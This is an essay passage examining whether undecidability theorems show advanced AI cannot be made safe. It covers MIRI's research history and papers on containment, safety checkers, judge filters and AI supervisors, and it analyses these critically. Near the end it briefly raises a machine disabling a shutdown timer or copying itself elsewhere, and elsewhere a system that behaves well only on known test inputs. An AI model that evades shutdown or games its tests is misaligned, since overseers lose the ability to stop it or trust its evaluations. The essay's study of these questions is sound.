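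Yudkowsky argued that every time a machine changes its own code, it might make a mistake that permanently distorts its purpose. He said testing would not be enough, because a policy that works 10,000 times in simulation may fail under the different conditions of the real world. Steinhardt answered that the institute was relying too much on proof. He also disagreed that people in AI generally acknowledged reflection, a machine's reasoning about itself, as an important problem, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Amodei didn't see why an AI would have to be dangerous just because it used a neural-network vision system that nobody understood exactly. Even Muehlhauser thought that the quickest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow methods, and he was right about the machine learning.

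The institute's published programme, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), also begins with the danger, citing the enormous effect that a superintelligent system could have on humanity and the need for caution when developing one. It introduces logic later, as one of the tools for dealing with that danger.

In this case, people who were already worried about AI turned to logic and put its theorems to good use. Their worry probably did not depend on the theorems. If Löb's theorem were false, a machine could trust a successor that reasons as it does, and self-improving AI would be a little easier to make safe, but Yudkowsky's other worries would be the same.

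Legg fits this pattern less well, since he studied Solomonoff's theory before he became concerned about AI. Yudkowsky, too, had read Hofstadter before he worried about AI. Mathematical logic was part of these people's education, and there is good evidence that it influenced which questions they asked and what they accepted as an answer. But when they explained why they were afraid, they talked about computing power, the speed of self-improvement and badly chosen goals.

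The institute has since largely given up this research. In 2020 it announced that it had lost confidence in its main technical programme of the previous few years. In January 2024 it said it was now putting policy and public communication first, and it called for an international agreement to stop progress towards machines more intelligent than people until researchers understand them much better. Later that year it parted with the team that had worked on the mathematics of agents. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue mainly that companies grow AI systems through training without understanding the result, and so cannot choose the systems' goals. The argument is about machine learning and requires no knowledge of Gödel's or Löb's work.

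## Do undecidability theorems show that advanced AI cannot be made safe?

While Yudkowsky's institute was using logic to look for safe designs, other writers were using it to argue that nobody can guarantee safety. They rely mostly on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Turing's work implies that no program can solve the halting problem, and Rice extended this limit to almost every question about what programs do.

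Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others don't, such as ever printing the letter X. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having more than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

### A perfect test for harm

Suppose that someone has written a program called Harm. Given any program R and any input D, it correctly answers whether running R on D will harm people. We could then use it to solve the halting problem for any program M and input x:

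1. Write a new program that runs M on x and then does something harmful, such as cutting off the power to a hospital. M only calculates, so it does no harm by itself.
2. If M stops on x, the new program goes on to its last instruction and cuts off the power. If M runs for ever, it never gets that far.
3. The new program is therefore harmful exactly if M stops on x.
4. Ask Harm about the new program. The answer tells us whether M stops on x.

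No program can solve the halting problem, so there is no such program as Harm.

For example, M could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, and more than 250 years later mathematicians had still not proved or disproved this. Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to determine whether the hospital was in danger.

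Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this argument to superintelligent machines in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. An earlier version with the same title (2016) already included the proof. Containing a machine, in their sense, requires simulating it in isolation to work out whether it will harm people, without letting it act. Since no program can always work this out, they conclude that total containment is impossible.

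A theorem about all programs doesn't automatically apply to one superintelligent machine. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence will contain a program that includes every program a universal machine can run, and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. The theorem then applies to a single machine, because a universal machine will imitate any program in its input. No test can correctly predict, for every input, whether that machine will stop.

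But the assumption also covers ordinary phones, which can run any program that fits in their memory, and nobody concludes that phones are impossible to contain. The proof also assumes that the machine can do harm. If nothing connects the computer to the hospital, its last instruction has no effect, whatever M does.

### One test for all programs, or a proof about one

Soon after the paper appeared in the journal, CSER, the Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, argued in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the proof does not rule out practical work on the safety of future AI systems. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that powerful AI cannot be contained, writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues succeeded in their proof "only for arbitrary programs".

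This limit matters because people rarely need to judge arbitrary programs. A structural engineer can't calculate whether every possible heap of steel would stay up, but she can choose a bridge design that she knows how to calculate. Programmers can also choose designs that are easy to check. Deleting the last line of the program would protect the hospital without anyone having to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

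A checker can also block every program it can't prove harmless. Suppose it searches for an hour for a proof that a program is harmless, and blocks the program if it doesn't find one. As long as its rules of proof are sound and its description of the world is accurate, it will never approve a harmful program. Rice's theorem implies only that it will also block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no checker can classify every program correctly, but a checker doesn't need to do that to block all the harmful ones.

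This is reassuring only to the extent that the checker would approve useful programs, since a checker that blocks everything is safe but useless. AI companies also choose designs mainly for their performance, and training produces billions of numbers about which it is very hard to prove anything interesting. So the objection defeats the claim that safe AI is mathematically impossible, but it doesn't show that the systems companies build are safe, or that anyone can check them.

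### Finite memory

Real computers, unlike Turing's machines, have finite memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states, which is 1,048,576 for 20 bits. If a 20-bit computer receives no outside input and has not stopped after 1,048,576 steps, it must have been in the same state twice, so it will repeat the same steps for ever. Running it for that many steps therefore solves the halting problem for this computer.

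The method soon becomes useless. With 300 bits of memory there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has many billions of bits. Finite memory turns a question that no program can answer in every case into one that a program could answer given an absurd amount of time.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose a more practical approach in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, published in *Scientific Reports*. They accept that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI will always behave as its makers intend. But they argue that engineers can start with a few components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways they have proved preserve safety. Engineers could build an unlimited number of different systems this way and know that every one was safe.

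Their simplest example is a neural network in which signals travel in only one direction. It does a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. If its input has *L* bits, one can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check whether each output is acceptable. Adding a filter takes much less computation. A second program, the judge, checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system gives a harmless standard answer instead. The combined system never gives an output that the judge would reject.

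Melo and colleagues point out that loops can undo this guarantee. A language model called once will stop, because its makers limit the length of its answer. But an agent calls the model repeatedly, deciding each time what to do next, and may never finish. A judge that checks one answer at a time can also miss harm that takes several steps. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to have a built-in end, which they compare to mortality. A counter, for example, could force the system into a final state after a certain number of steps.

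They reply to the objection that real computers are finite by arguing that checking one computer exhaustively takes a much larger computer, which would take a still larger one to check. They want practical limits, and suggest 2⁸⁰ possibilities instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ is optimistic, because a computer checking a billion possibilities a second would need about 38 million years.

The title of their paper overstates what the argument shows, as they partly acknowledge. A machine that is certain to stop can still be unsafe, since a program can delete a hospital's records in a second and then stop. Knowing that the machine will halt only makes it possible in principle to check whether it is safe. They also admit that the main practical difficulty with the filter would be writing the judge. This is again Wiener's problem of making sure that the purpose we give a machine is the one we really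 want, which has nothing to do with undecidability.

### Systems that change themselves

Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, of the University Jaume I in Spain, answered Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). This is a preprint and does not name any journal or conference that has reviewed it. He defines an "alignment property" as any set of behaviours that includes at least one behaviour, which counts as safe, and leaves out at least one, which counts as unsafe. His main theorem is that no procedure for certifying highly capable systems can have all of these qualities:

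- it never certifies an unsafe system;
- it certifies every safe one;
- it works in a reasonable amount of time.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can check a single fixed system with finite memory by going through every possibility, although this may take impossibly long, as it would for chess, with its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. But a system that rewrites itself may turn into one that nobody has checked. He therefore thinks a useful guarantee would have to cover every finite system it might become, and he cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can tell, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof uses the halting problem. For any machine M, one can write a statement that describes a completed run of M, and some finite structure fits that description exactly if M halts.

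He also applies Rice's theorem to whether a system's next modification will affect its safety, which is another question about behaviour. If such modifications can make safe systems unsafe, then under some technical conditions no program can answer this question in every case. He argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor able to understand everything the first one does would be just as hard to certify.

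Much of this depends on his definition of "general". He calls a system "narrow" rather than general once it has permanently stopped changing its behaviour. A model that could do every human job would therefore count as narrow if its makers froze it before release, and his theorem about self-modification would not apply to it. He also grants that the theorem need not apply if engineers allow only a small, fixed set of changes. The system would then lose some of its ability to improve itself, but many people would accept that.

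Another of his results is about testing. If a checker approves any system that correctly handles a finite set of inputs known in advance, one can construct a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. Similarly, pupils who have seen an exam can pass it without knowing the subject. The result is true, but proving it doesn't require Gödel's or Turing's work.

Teachers therefore keep the questions secret, and testers can do something similar. Suppose a program goes wrong on 1% of the inputs it will meet in use. If the testers choose 1,000 of these inputs at random, the program's chance of passing every test is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The theorem doesn't cover secret random tests. But a program that goes wrong on one input in a billion would almost certainly pass them, and one such mistake might cause a disaster.

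Gumbau Mezquita does not claim to have shown that advanced AI will be unsafe. He writes that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question, which no general theorem can answer in advance. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues go further in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). They use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently general AI will behave unpredictably and that perfect alignment is therefore unattainable. But an unpredictable system isn't necessarily misaligned. Even if no test can identify every safe program, safe programs may still exist, and people may be able to build one and prove that it is safe.

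Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose accepting misalignment and having AI agents with different aims keep each other in check. In their experiment, language models debated ten ethical questions while a person or another model made provocative arguments. The models that anyone can download and modify changed their opinions more often than the commercial ones. This is evidence about how easily chatbots change their opinions, but it has little bearing on undecidability. If undecidability did rule out controlling a single agent, adding more agents wouldn't help, because programs running together amount to one large program.

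### Trusting the checker

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), by Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California, is more careful about its conclusion. The paper thanks anonymous reviewers but names no journal or conference that accepted it. Panigrahy and Sharan use these definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know".
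- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- The system reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human being has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all of these properties. Suppose A is an AI system that judges whether programs are harmless, always gives an answer or says "don't know", and does no harm itself. Consider a program that submits its own text to A. If A answers "harmless", the program does something harmful. Otherwise the program stops at once.

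If A answered "harmless", the program would do harm, so A would be wrong. If A answered "harmful", the program would do nothing, so A would also be wrong. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", in which case the program does no harm. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that the program is harmless, but A can't give that answer.

The argument resembles Lucas's, but Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human minds surpass every machine. Lucas could not explain how he knew that a machine was consistent. They make this knowledge an assumption and call it trust. This makes the theorem valid, but it also weakens what the theorem implies about reasoning. A could work out for itself that *if* it is accurate, the program is harmless. The person gets further only by assuming that A is accurate, and the definition allows this assumption to rest on nothing more than a good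 record in tests. (Löb's theorem explains why a system that relies on proof can't simply make the same assumption about itself.)

Panigrahy and Sharan point out that adding the missing answer to A doesn't help, for the same reason that adding axioms didn't help against Lucas. They agree that these are worst cases and that an accurate system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The program in the proof is artificial because it has to consult A about itself, but they speculate that such calls may become plausible as AI systems become more general.

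The theorems also have a version that holds when memory is finite. Suppose a program calls A to predict whether the program will still be running after a billion steps. If A answers yes, the program stops immediately. Otherwise it runs for ever. If A is accurate, the program can't stop within the billion steps, and proving this takes only a few lines. But if A answered yes quickly, the program would stop early and make A wrong, so A must either answer "don't know" or take nearly a billion steps itself. An accurate system may therefore need far longer to answer a decidable question than a person who trusts the system to be accurate.

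The original example is less alarming for safety than it looks, though. A refuses to approve a harmless program, and the program is harmless because A refuses. If A were guarding a power station, the result would be one false alarm.

### Hallucination and a modest comparison

Writers have also used Gödel's theorem to explain why language models "hallucinate", or confidently state falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) describes several such attempts. Sourav Banerjee and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model can't verify its own answers because its training data are incomplete. In Karpowicz's account, "incomplete" here means that some facts are missing, which is not what Gödel meant by the word. In the same year, Ziwei Xu and colleagues instead used computability theory to prove that no language model can learn every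 computable function, so every model must be wrong about something. But Suzuki and colleagues showed in 2025 that with enough good data, the errors can become so rare that they hardly matter.

Karpowicz instead treats the parts of a language model as bidders that compete to influence the answer, and uses a theorem from economics to show that several desirable qualities can conflict. Suppose one part of a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their errors are −log₂(0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits and −log₂(0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits, an average of about 1.74 bits. If the model averages the two probabilities, the word gets 0.5 and the error is 1 bit. Karpowicz interprets the difference of about 0.74 bits as confidence that comes from combining the parts and not from any evidence. If both parts had given the word a probability of 0.5, there would be no difference.

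He explains that his results hold only under stated conditions, and that overconfidence doesn't make an answer false. He also compares them with Gödel's theorems, but calls this "a historical analogy for orientation" and says that his results neither follow from Gödel's nor have the same scope. This is a good model for others who mention Gödel in connection with AI, because it gives readers an idea of what an impossibility theorem is without suggesting that Gödel proved anything about chatbots.

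### Did the theorems add to the worry?

By 1960 Turing, Good and Wiener had all written about the dangers of intelligent machines without relying on undecidability, although Turing's proof dated from 1936 and Rice's theorem from 1953. The papers discussed here that apply these theorems to superintelligence and alignment date from 2016 or later.

The papers present the worry as older than their proofs. Alfonseca and colleagues write that scientists and philosophers have "revived" a discussion about catastrophic risks, and they trace the origins of this "neo-fear" of superintelligence before giving their proofs. Panigrahy and Sharan cite Wiener's 1950 book and Turing's 1951 talk as early expressions of concern. The new arguments depend on Turing's and Rice's results, but the worry predates those arguments and did not depend on the results.

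A theorem borrowed from logic can still strengthen a worry about AI. The fourth premise of AI risk is that people may be unable to check or stop advanced machines, and these theorems concern only the checking. Undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from stopping a program, since a timer that cuts off the power after an hour works on any program, even one whose behaviour nobody can predict. The timer may fail if the machine disables it or copies itself elsewhere, but that concern comes from Omohundro's argument about what a capable machine would have reason to do, which doesn't rely on undecidability.

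The theorems do rule out a program that could always determine correctly whether any given AI system is safe. This adds only a little to the fourth premise, because people who want to check today's systems run into other difficulties long before they reach this limit. They would have to define harm precisely enough for a program to detect it, and understand what a system's billions of trained numbers do. Nobody knows how to do either, even for a single system with finite memory, where Turing's theorem is no obstacle.
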